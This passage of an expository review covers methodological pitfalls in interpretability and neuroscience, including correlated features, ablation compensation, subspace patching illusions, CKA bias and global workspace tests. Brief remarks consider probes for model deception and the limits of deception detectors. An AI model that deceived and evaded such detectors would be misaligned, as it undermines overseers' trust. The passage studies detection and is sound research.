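A chance result tends to disappear when someone repeats the experiment, but a result that comes from a correlated property will still appear, so it is harder to catch.

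Neuroscientists increasingly judge artificial networks by how well they predict brain activity. The Brain-Score platform, for example, ranks models on benchmarks that include neural recordings. In The Transmitter, Gershman objects that prediction cannot replace explanation, because a model can predict well from something that is not a cause. Toneva calls the scores useful but sometimes misleading. Large models represent so many properties of their input that one of them may match the brain for reasons unrelated to any shared mechanism.

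Her example, in which text-only models predicted activity in the auditory cortex through word length, matches an experiment she published with co-authors. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) used brain scans of six people who had read and listened to the same stories from a radio programme. They trained a linear model to predict each voxel's signal from a language model's activations, and tested it on held-out scans. They then divided each voxel's prediction score by how well the other participants' scans predicted the same voxel, a version of the noise ceiling.

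To find out what the predictions depended on, they removed one simple property at a time from the activations. Let $W$ be the activations and $L$ the number of letters in each two-second stretch of the story. A regression finds the weights $\theta$ with which $L$ best predicts $W$, and the researchers keep only what is left over:

$$r = W - L\theta$$

They then fitted the brain model again, using $r$ instead of $W$.

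An idealised example shows why this can separate letters from sounds even though the two are correlated. Suppose that a voxel tracks the number of sounds exactly, and that the numbers of letters and sounds have a correlation of 0.9. A model that only counts letters will score 0.9, which looks excellent, but its score will fall to zero after the researchers remove the number of letters. A model that counts sounds will start at 1. Letters predict 81% of the variance in its count, so removing them will lower its score to $\sqrt{0.19}$, or 0.44.

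In the experiment, Oota and colleagues removed a range of properties of this kind, from letter counts to the frequencies present in the sound. The results for listening were:

| | Early auditory cortex | Language regions |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on text | Good prediction, almost entirely due to simple properties of the text | Good prediction, most of which remained |
| Models trained on speech | Very good prediction, much of which remained | Weaker prediction, which fell to chance |

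Among the text properties, the number of letters mattered most. When participants were reading, removing it from BERT reduced the fit by 80–100% in early visual areas but by at most 20% in language regions. So although this control discredited text models as accounts of hearing, in language regions it strengthened the case for them and weakened the case for speech models, which had seemed to predict those regions fairly well.

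This control can rule out only the properties that somebody thought to remove. It also removes only what a linear regression can find, which is enough here because the brain model is linear too. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports the percentage by which the fit drops after such a removal. In the idealised example, though, the fit drops by 56% even for the model that really counts sounds, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it mostly counts letters.

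Probes can pick up correlated properties in the same way. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. The probe may have learned something else that accompanied the concept in its training examples. If every deceptive reply in the examples is long, a probe for deception may measure length. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on long honest replies and short deceptive ones.

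### How interventions mislead

Researchers often intervene to rule out correlated properties, but an intervention can affect more than its target. In a zebra finch study by Otchy and colleagues (2015), cited by Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing a song region also disrupted circuits downstream. The birds recovered after the region was lesioned, so a researcher who had seen only the effects of silencing would have overestimated the region's role. The lesion result is imperfect evidence too, since the remaining tissue might have taken over the region's function.

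In language models, ablation can instead make a part look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied how later components partly make up for an ablated attention head. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 1. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one raises its contribution to 3. The total falls from 4 to 3, so the first head appears to be worth 1 point. If the researcher also holds the later head at its normal activation, the total falls to 1, a loss of 3 points. Both measurements are correct, but the first is of what the network loses in practice, while the second is of what the head contributes when the rest of the network cannot react.

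Parts that always do the same job cause a similar problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, parts A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are equally small. But when the input is 0, setting either part to 1 changes the output to 1. A researcher who tests both parts this way will find that each affects the output, so neither small circuit is the whole mechanism.

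**Subspace illusions.** Patching can also produce an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) described this for *subspace patching*, in which a researcher exchanges only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. Imagine a layer with two activations, $x$ and $y$. The first, $x$, is 1 on sentences about the Eiffel Tower and −1 on sentences about the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second, $y$, can affect the output but is always 0 on these sentences. The information about the city that the network uses travels by another path and contributes $c$, which is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The output is $c + 2y$, and a positive value means Paris.

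A researcher now runs the Colosseum sentence and patches in activations from the Eiffel Tower sentence:

| What the researcher patches | $(x, y)$ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 (Rome) |
| $x$ only | (1, 0) | −1 (Rome) |
| $y$ only | (−1, 0) | −1 (Rome) |
| The diagonal direction, halfway between $x$ and $y$ | (0, 1) | 1 (Paris) |

Patching along the diagonal changes the answer exactly as it would if this layer stored the city. The value along the diagonal differs between the two sentences only because of $x$, and it affects the output only because of $y$. Neither activation plays any part in the network's normal answer. A program that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well choose one like this. A researcher could expose the problem by patching $x$ and $y$ separately, or by noticing that the state (0, 1) never occurs when the network runs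 normally. Someone who only wants to steer the network could still use the diagonal, because patching along it changes the answer.

**Edits in the wrong place.** Researchers who have located a fact in a network sometimes test the claim by editing the weights there. If the network then completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", the location seems right. But Hase and colleagues (2023), and others since, found that edits can also work outside the location a method had identified. Suppose an early layer retrieves "Paris" and a late layer passes it on. An engineer can change the late layer so that it replaces "Paris" with "Rome" whenever the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower, even though that layer never stored the fact. A fair test would therefore compare the edit with equally large edits in other layers. If they all work, the edit's success is not evidence that the fact is stored in the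 edited layer.

### Descriptions that fail on new data

An explanation can also describe the original data correctly but fail on other data. Simplified descriptions are particularly prone to this because a researcher has to decide what to leave out. Friedman and colleagues studied the problem in simplified versions of trained networks. Gershman summarises their result as showing that a low-dimensional description can adequately describe a model's behaviour on its training data and still fail on data of a different kind.

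Suppose a network's output is the sum of two independent components of a layer's activity. In the training text, one component has a variance of 99. The other tracks deeply nested brackets and has a variance of 1, because such brackets are rare. A description that keeps only the larger component explains 99% of the output's variance, and most people would accept it. In computer code, where nested brackets are common, the second component's variance might also be 99. The same description would then explain only half of the output's variance, even though the network has not changed and both measurements are correct.

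Circuits can fail in the same way. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) on circuits like this. Ablating them suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts, but they are brittle when the prompts change.

Gershman gives a medical example of the same error. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, relieves symptoms by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program could learn to use headaches to predict which patients will improve. Its predictions would fail once patients took painkillers, which stop the headaches but not the improvement. Predictions based on dopamine would still hold. Gershman uses this to connect prediction with explanation, arguing that causal relations are those that continue to allow accurate predictions after an intervention has removed the accidental ones. But he adds that researchers have to measure and manipulate a system's parts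 to find out which relations are causal.

For this reason, another test set from the same source is a weak check. A better check uses data on which the omitted part should matter. In the bracket example, the researcher would look for texts where the discarded component is unusually active.

### A checklist of controls

Most of these controls take little computation in an artificial network. The test described above needs only twenty random networks to reach the 5% level, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Shuffling labels requires no retraining, but in animals several of the controls need a new experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report how much their explanation varies with the random seed, the dataset and the analysis choices, and that they list all the explanations that fit equally well. Passing every control makes the common errors less likely,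 but the explanation may still be wrong.

| Error | Control |
|---|---|
| Chance findings among many tests | Correct for the number of tests |
| An effect exaggerated by selection | Measure the selected part again on new data |
| A method that finds structure in anything | Run it on random networks, or with parts of the method itself frozen at random values |
| A correlated property | Remove that property, or choose inputs that separate it from the one of interest |
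| Silencing that disrupts other circuits | Compare sudden with lasting inactivation, and record the areas downstream |
| Compensation for an ablated part | Hold later parts at their normal activations |
| Redundant parts | Ablate them together, and set each to a chosen value |
| Patching that opens an unused route | Patch the components of the direction separately, and check that the new state occurs in normal runs |
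| An edit that would work anywhere | Make equally large edits in other places |
| A description that holds only for the original data | Test it where the omitted parts should matter |

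## Is it enough that a model predicts or a method works?

These controls matter to researchers who want an explanation, but not all researchers want one. The neuroscientist Jack Gallant runs a laboratory that reconstructs what people are seeing from brain scans. In 2016 someone asked him about explaining mental processes through brain activity. "I don't care about explaining anything," he answered. "All I care about is predicting." In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Bryce Gessell recalls that this shocked him because philosophers of science emphasize explanation so much.

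Interpretability researchers have a similar disagreement. Some think it is enough for a method to make a model more reliable, even if nobody can fully explain how the model works.

### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

An essay in The Transmitter's *The big picture* series argues that neuroscientists will gain insight into complex recordings by training large models on vast amounts of data. Gershman, also in The Transmitter, denies that such models can replace explanation on their own. He considers a relation causal if a prediction based on it still holds after an intervention, but even such a prediction does not by itself reveal the underlying mechanism.

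The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, makes the stronger claim that the more accurately a model predicts, the less it helps scientists understand the brain. She borrows a criterion from the philosophy of physics, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. An oracle that predicted every observation but gave no hint of how it did so would fail this test.

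Her main example is the decoding of arm movements from the motor cortex. An algorithm from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction $\theta_i$ and that its response, measured from its average rate, is $r_i = \cos(\theta - \theta_i)$ for a movement in direction $\theta$. To decode a movement, the algorithm draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, scales it by the response, and adds up the arrows:

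$$\sum_i r_i\,(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$$

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, the sum is (1.73, 1), which points in the correct direction. The algorithm also assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread. If a fifth neuron also prefers right, the sum becomes (2.60, 1), which points only 21 degrees above rightward. We can predict this kind of error without calculating it, because the estimate always leans towards the directions that most neurons prefer.

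Neuroscientists now believe that both assumptions are false. The algorithm and its relatives still worked well for decades, partly because the brain compensates for the second error when it controls a device in real time. Later decoders use recurrent networks and predict better. Chirimuuta argues that they would be hard to understand even if all their equations were written out, because the equations have so many terms that interact nonlinearly. She thinks scientists often gain understanding from idealisations that are literally false, and she doesn't claim that the older model is closer to the truth.

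Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she conflates understanding a model with understanding the brain by means of a model. They accept that complicated models may be harder to understand, but argue that scientists can learn more from partly understanding an accurate model than from completely understanding a poor one. In their example, five factors produce some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two numbers that may or may not correspond to any of the factors, and he understands it perfectly but predicts badly. Alice's model approximates all five factors. She forgets one of them and makes mistakes with the others, but still predicts better than Bob, so Crook and Kästner credit her with the better understanding.

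The distinction is sound, but the example assumes part of what it is supposed to show. Alice wins because she predicts better, but the dispute is about whether better prediction amounts to better understanding. Her model also has one term for each real factor, whereas researchers usually do not know which parts of a trained network correspond to anything in the brain.

Crook and Kästner describe a more persuasive study, on working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to remember items through a delay, some with synapses that changed briefly after use and some without. Both kinds could remember the items despite distractions. The networks with changing synapses performed better after losing connections, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Because the researchers had chosen how the two kinds of network would differ, they could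 learn something about what such synapses might do for memory without deciphering either kind.

Crook and Kästner concede that whether complex models deepen understanding is an empirical question. In vision, one obstacle is that image classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely on shape. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expects criticism of these models to lead researchers to try to reconcile explanatory and predictive models.

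### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion lets us check whether a good predictor has found the right mechanism, because we know the mechanism, which we don't for the brain. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately by using the ellipses in which they move. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of force behind them.

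Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) above 0.9999. To find out what it had learned, they trained it further on small datasets for new tasks and looked at how it extrapolated. Many rules can fit a small dataset, so the rule a network arrives at reflects its *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend towards rules that depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

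It did not. Across 100 such datasets, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between the bodies. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best described them, in five separate samples of solar systems. It returned five different laws, all wrong, and three of them did not contain the distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

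The strange formulas show that the network had no consistent law of gravity to apply to the new task. But the network does not necessarily use these formulas, because a search of this kind always returns a formula, even if the predictions follow no simple rule.

Vafa and colleagues suggest a reason, using the board game Othello, in which different positions can allow the same legal moves. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves, which was all the network had needed to predict the next move. They also measured whether a model gives the same answer for move sequences that lead to the same board, with 1 as a perfect score. After training on the same small tasks, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and a copy without that earlier training scored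 0.71. The earlier training improved this score for four other types of network but made them worse at telling different boards apart.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the form of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more closely related than any other two. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Such imprecision would make it hard for a network to compute distances, and therefore forces.

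Liu and colleagues therefore used plain numbers for the coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, since otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the time step $\Delta t$ is short and the strength of the sun's pull, $GM$, is fixed:

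$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

For example, a planet might move on a circle of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. If its last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next one. The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that has access to many past positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

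| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the force ($R^2$) | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| How well a probe reads the ellipse ($R^2$) | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error when predicting many steps ahead | Higher | Lower |

The network with the more exact representation of force predicted less accurately, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that resembles Kepler. This fits Chirimuuta's worry about prediction, although neither network is easier to interpret than the other.

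The probes show that the force is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The setting is also simpler than the original, with a fixed $GM$. If the sun's mass varied between systems, two positions would no longer be enough, because it takes at least a third to work out how strongly the sun pulls.

### Usefulness in place of understanding

In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a pragmatic approach to interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should pick tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. Better scores on measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations would no longer count as progress. The experiments with random networks and partly random autoencoders support disregarding such scores, because the scores hardly changed when the networks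 or autoencoders had learned little or nothing.

The more ambitious goal is to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", as a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues put it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme of a third workshop on the subject, described in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, to encourage debate between the two camps.

Some safety claims are about what a model lacks, which is a good reason to want a complete account of it. Finding and disabling one circuit for deception does not rule out a second, and neither does building a detector that catches every lie in a test set. But if trained networks are as hard to analyse as Adolfi and colleagues' worst case, it may not be feasible to give a complete account of the models where it would matter most.

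Orgad and colleagues (2026) also want the field to judge its findings by what people can do with them. Aghzal and colleagues cite them as noting that few findings have so far led to concrete improvements in performance. Aghzal and colleagues count usefulness as part of explaining a model, and their study of invented website actions allows a comparison. The last column below combines the study's correction and error rates, assuming that both rates hold for all 2,071 actions and that every spoiled action becomes invalid.

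| Intervention | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled | Invalid actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 32.6% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% | 9.6% |
| All heads in layer 22, ordinary units in layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31.3% |
| Ten heads chosen by a causal test, units in layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27, units in layers 22–24 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 49.3% |

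Steering helped far more than any attempt to adjust particular components, and two of those attempts would have done more harm than good. This is evidence for the pragmatists, since steering worked even though nobody knows how the model computes the direction.

However, the benefit depends on how often the model invents actions. If a fraction $p$ of the actions are invented, steering corrects $0.85p$ and spoils $0.07(1-p)$, so it helps only when $p$ is above 7.6%. With steering, a better model that invented 5% of its actions would end up with 7.4% invalid ones. A much simpler method is to have a program check whether the chosen action is on the list and ask the model again if it isn't. An engineer should compare steering with this method as well as with doing nothing.

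Sparse autoencoders have often done little better than simple alternatives, or worse, as in the audits for hidden behaviours and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. According to Joshi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on autoencoder features fail when the data change. Joshi and colleagues think this is a reason to improve how researchers train and test autoencoders rather than abandon them.

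Other work has been more useful. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues in which concepts from inside a chess-playing network improved grandmasters' play. The grandmasters didn't need a complete account of the network to benefit.

### When success is evidence about a mechanism

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. One can put this in terms of odds. Let $M$ and $M'$ be two possible mechanisms, and $S$ a success on some test. Then

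$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M' \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid M')} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(M')}$$

For ordinary orbits, a network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces would both predict well. If each has a 95% chance of passing the test, the ratio of those chances is 1, so success doesn't help us tell which network we have. If a passing star nudged the planet halfway through the sequence, an ellipse fitted to all the positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while the force rule, which uses only two positions, would work again once both came from after the nudge. If the force network has a 90% chance of passing this second test and the ellipse network 10%, success turns even odds into nine to one in favor of the force network. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force law would cope better with unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

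How much a researcher needs to know about the mechanism also depends on the task. Suppose a network represents speech with strength $s$ and music with strength $m$, but a method recovers the mixtures $u = s + m$ and $v = s - m$ instead. A linear classifier can still detect speech perfectly, because $s = (u + v)/2$. But suppose a recording contains both speech and music at strength 1, so that $u = 2$ and $v = 0$. If someone labels $u$ "speech" and sets it to zero to remove the speech, the music disappears too. Joshi and colleagues suggest different standards for different tasks. Classification works despite any such mixing, and steering may need only the right group of directions, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features.

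A correct finding can also be of little use. Aghzal and colleagues scrambled different parts of the model's input and measured how likely it was to write "Search", a typical target of its invented actions. The probability was 0.67 when they scrambled the task description and 0.33 when they scrambled the list of available actions, so the list influences the choice. But they could not tell which property of the list was responsible, so they had nothing specific to change. In half of the steps where the model chose a valid action, it had used that action before, so it could recover it from its own history when the list was scrambled.

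## What can interpretability borrow from neuroscience?

Aghzal and colleagues knew that the list of available actions influenced their model, but not which property of the list did. Psychologists and neuroscientists face this problem whenever they study perception, and they usually deal with it by changing one property of the input at a time. Interpretability researchers have learned a good deal from such behavioural experiments. They have also adopted neuroscientists' methods for comparing representations and finding selective units. Fixed-point analysis works on recurrent networks but is hard to apply to transformers, and using the graph measures of network neuroscience is mostly still a proposal. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic borrowed a theory from neuroscience, testing whether a language model has something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information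 conscious.

### Behaviour before mechanisms

He and colleagues recommend finding out what a system does before searching for the parts that do it. One of their examples is how the brain locates a sound. Behavioural experiments in the 1930s established that the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear is important. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism that used this difference, which gave physiologists something specific to look for. In his proposal, slow nerve fibres delay the two signals by different amounts, and each cell in a row responds when both reach it together. If a sound reaches the left ear 0.3 milliseconds early, the cell whose left-hand fibre adds 0.3 milliseconds of delay responds. The position of the active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

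*Psychophysics* is the study of how people respond to precisely controlled stimuli. Geirhos and colleagues applied a similar method to image classifiers in 2018. In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two the network used. The researchers made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, so a search for a circuit that detects the shape of a cat would have targeted something they hardly used. Geirhos and colleagues used this result to design training that reduced the bias toward texture, and later work suggested that the bias came from the training data rather than the networks' architecture.

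Behaviour can also indicate which algorithm to look for. Some language models can decode simple ciphers, such as one that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Citing work by McCoy and colleagues, He and colleagues suggest first thinking of such a model as searching for probable text, because it learned by predicting text, and only then looking for an abstract decoding circuit. A researcher can test this without examining the model's internals. If the model simply shifts letters, it should decode "mat the on sat cat the" as reliably as "the cat sat on the mat".

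Neuroscientists also study natural behaviour, such as when an animal leaves a patch of food that is running out. Natural behaviour is harder to define for an artificial network. He et al. suggest studying what a model does with the inputs it receives in actual use, for instance which kinds of false statement its users encounter most. They warn that a result for one model may not hold for another.

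The neuroscientist György Buzsáki objects to starting with behaviour at all. He argues that researchers who begin with everyday terms such as "memory" will find only mechanisms that fit those terms, and that they should instead document what neurons do and then ask what that activity could be useful for. His objection applies to some extent to "planning" and "deception", which researchers took from descriptions of people. It hardly applies to the experiment on shape and texture, because both are properties of the images, and researchers didn't have to assume that the network had a faculty for either.

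### Comparing representations without matching units

*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, measures how similarly two networks, or a network and a brain, represent things. A researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, measures in each system how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are, and correlates the two sets of distances. This avoids having to match individual units, which is difficult because a unit in one system has no obvious counterpart in the other.

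Suppose that in one network the responses to a cat and a dog are 1 apart, those to a dog and a car 2 apart, and those to a cat and a car 3 apart. In a second network, the same three distances are 2, 4 and 6. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even if the second network has a hundred times as many units and none of them responds like any unit in the first.

A match of this kind doesn't show how either system produces its responses or whether it uses the distances. The match also depends on the stimuli. If all the animals stand on grass and all the cars on asphalt, two systems that only distinguish green from grey will match closely.

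*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a less obvious problem. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one has learned from images and another from text. Part of the evidence was that larger networks had higher similarity scores. One common score is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a relative of representational similarity analysis. It takes the pattern of similarities among one system's responses to different stimuli and compares it with the same pattern in another system.

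The score rises with the width of the networks even when they have nothing in common. If each of $n$ stimuli produces $d$ numbers of pure, independent noise in both networks, the expected CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d}{n + d}$$

With 1,024 stimuli, two networks with 1,024 numbers each would score about 0.5, and two with 8,192 numbers each would score about 0.89. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs, any of which could match well by chance.

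To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the stimuli so that, say, a picture of a dog is paired with a text about bridges. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. Let $\tau$ be the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

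A score of 0.55 looks respectable, but if $\tau$ is 0.5 it becomes 0.1.

The researchers applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all stimuli | 0.86 | 0.45 |
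| Procrustes distance | How well one set of responses can be rotated onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten stimuli are closest to each stimulus | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Whether models appear to converge depends on how similarity is measured. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which stimuli are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

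Two networks can easily agree on neighbours but not on distances. Here is an invented case with six words:

| Distance between | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, car and truck, or apple and pear | 1 | 1 |
| Any animal and any vehicle | 3 | 9 |
| Any animal and any fruit | 9 | 3 |
| Any vehicle and any fruit | 9 | 9 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the correlation between the two sets of 15 distances is only 0.21.

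*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the interpretation is still open because the measures differ in two ways. CKA covers all the stimuli and compares how similar they are to one another, while the neighbour measure covers only the closest stimuli and compares which ones they are. Gröger and colleagues partly separated these differences by showing that a version of CKA restricted to short distances found no agreement either. Their results on real networks rest mainly on CKA, so they are more a warning to users of representational similarity analysis than a test of it.

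### Selecting units by their responses

A *functional localiser* picks out the parts of a system that respond most to one kind of input. Neuroscientists use localisers because the same function sits in slightly different places in different people's brains. To find the language areas, they scan each person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

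Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models. When they ablated the units that responded most selectively to language, performance on language tasks fell far more than when they ablated random units. This result is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found for class-selective units, because AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a different kind of selectivity and removed many units at once.

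Most of the evidence here comes from the ablation, because a localiser that selects the top 1% of 4,000 units will return 40 units even in a network with random weights. Random units are also a lenient comparison for the ablation. If the selected units have unusually large activations, setting them to zero disturbs the network more, whatever they represent. Units from the same layers with similarly large activations would be a fairer comparison.

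Some assumptions that are reasonable for people may fail in language models. A person reads a made-up word as one word, but a model's tokeniser usually splits it into several fragments, so the selected units might respond to familiar tokens rather than to sentences. A language model also receives every problem as text, whereas a person can work out a sum without putting it into words, so damage to the model's handling of language may look like damage to its reasoning.

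### Following activity to where it settles

In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to work out what a trained recurrent network computes by treating it, like a looping brain circuit, as a system that moves through a space of states. Let $h_t$ be the network's activations at step $t$, $x$ its input, and $F$ the function that its weights define, so that $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x)$. At a *fixed point* $h^*$, the activations stay where they are:

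$$F(h^*, x) = h^*$$

A program can find such points by starting from many states and adjusting each one to reduce $\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$. The researcher then works out whether a small displacement from each point grows or shrinks.

A network with a single unit is enough to show the idea. Suppose that

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + x_t)$$

When the input is zero, this network has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. Near 0, a small displacement doubles at each step, so the activation moves away. Near either of the other two points, it shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, so the activation returns. If the unit is at 0.957 and receives a single input of −3, it moves to −0.80 and then settles at −0.957. A single input of −1 only moves it to 0.72, and it then returns to 0.957. The unit therefore stores the sign of the last strong input, and a researcher can see this from the three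 points and the flow between them.

The same reasoning applies to networks with thousands of units, where no single unit has to behave like a memory. A network that stores three such signs independently needs $2^3 = 8$ stable points. In the line attractor that holds the eyes still, the stable points form a continuous line.

Fixed-point analysis assumes that the network applies the same function at every step and that the input stays constant for long enough. A transformer meets neither condition. Each layer has its own weights, so one layer may leave a state unchanged and the next may change it, and each new token changes the input. Some researchers have nevertheless begun to treat the sequence of states across layers as a trajectory. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 position paper, cites work of this kind by Fernando and Guitchounts. But fixed-point analysis has so far been shown to work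 on recurrent networks, and applying it to language models would need further justification.

### Networks as graphs

*A Path Already Walked* is mainly about borrowing a different method. Network neuroscientists treat the brain as a graph, with regions or cells as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and describe its overall shape with a few numbers. The paper proposes doing the same with transformers, arguing that interpretability researchers already draw circuits as graphs but rarely ask whether the whole graph has an unusual structure.

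One candidate measure is *small-worldness*. Let $C$ be how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other, and let $L$ be the average number of steps between two nodes. With the same quantities for random comparison graphs,

$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{rand}}{L / L_{rand}}$$

If a graph has $C = 0.4$ and $L = 2.4$, and the random graphs have $C = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, then $\sigma$ is about 3.3. Such a graph has tight local groups, but its routes are only slightly longer than those in a random graph.

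The result depends heavily on which random graphs the network is compared with. If a researcher includes only the connections between neighbouring layers of attention heads, three heads can never form a triangle, so $C$ is zero. The network would then look unusual compared with random graphs that ignore the layers, but only because it has layers. *A Path Already Walked* therefore asks researchers to declare five things in advance: what the nodes are, how effects become edges, which prompts they use, which features of the network the random graphs preserve, and which behaviour the graph should predict.

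The edges can come from weights, correlated activations or patching, and the three graphs may look quite different. For example, if fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but hardly changes its weights, the difference might show up only in the graphs from activations or patching.

The paper lists eight claims to test, each with a result that would count against it. Four of them are:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
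|---|---|
| Transformers have more small-world structure than comparison graphs, and their hubs help to predict behaviour | $\sigma$ is no higher than in the comparison graphs, and hubs predict no better than single units |
| Highly connected parts connect to one another unusually often, and they are also the important ones | Their connections are no denser than expected, or the overlap with important parts is random |
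| Groups of densely connected parts match known functions, such as copying or refusal | The match is no better than chance |
| The parts that graph theory picks as good control points are also good places to steer | The two sets of parts do not overlap |

*A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments on transformers. Its failure criteria are more than many proposals offer, but they don't fully protect against the main risk it identifies, which is the number of choices in the analysis. Three thresholds for counting an effect as an edge, two kinds of edge, two ways of treating direction and two kinds of random graph give 24 possible analyses. If these were independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. The paper recommends a narrow first study that uses two or three model families and separate data for discovery and confirmation.

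### A global workspace in a language model

Borrowing a theory is riskier than borrowing a measure, but a theory can suggest experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. According to *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that all the processors can read. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind, and use it in unfamiliar tasks.

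In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with the representations that a model could put into words, because psychologists usually judge whether a person is conscious of something by whether the person can report it. They take no position on whether these models have experiences.

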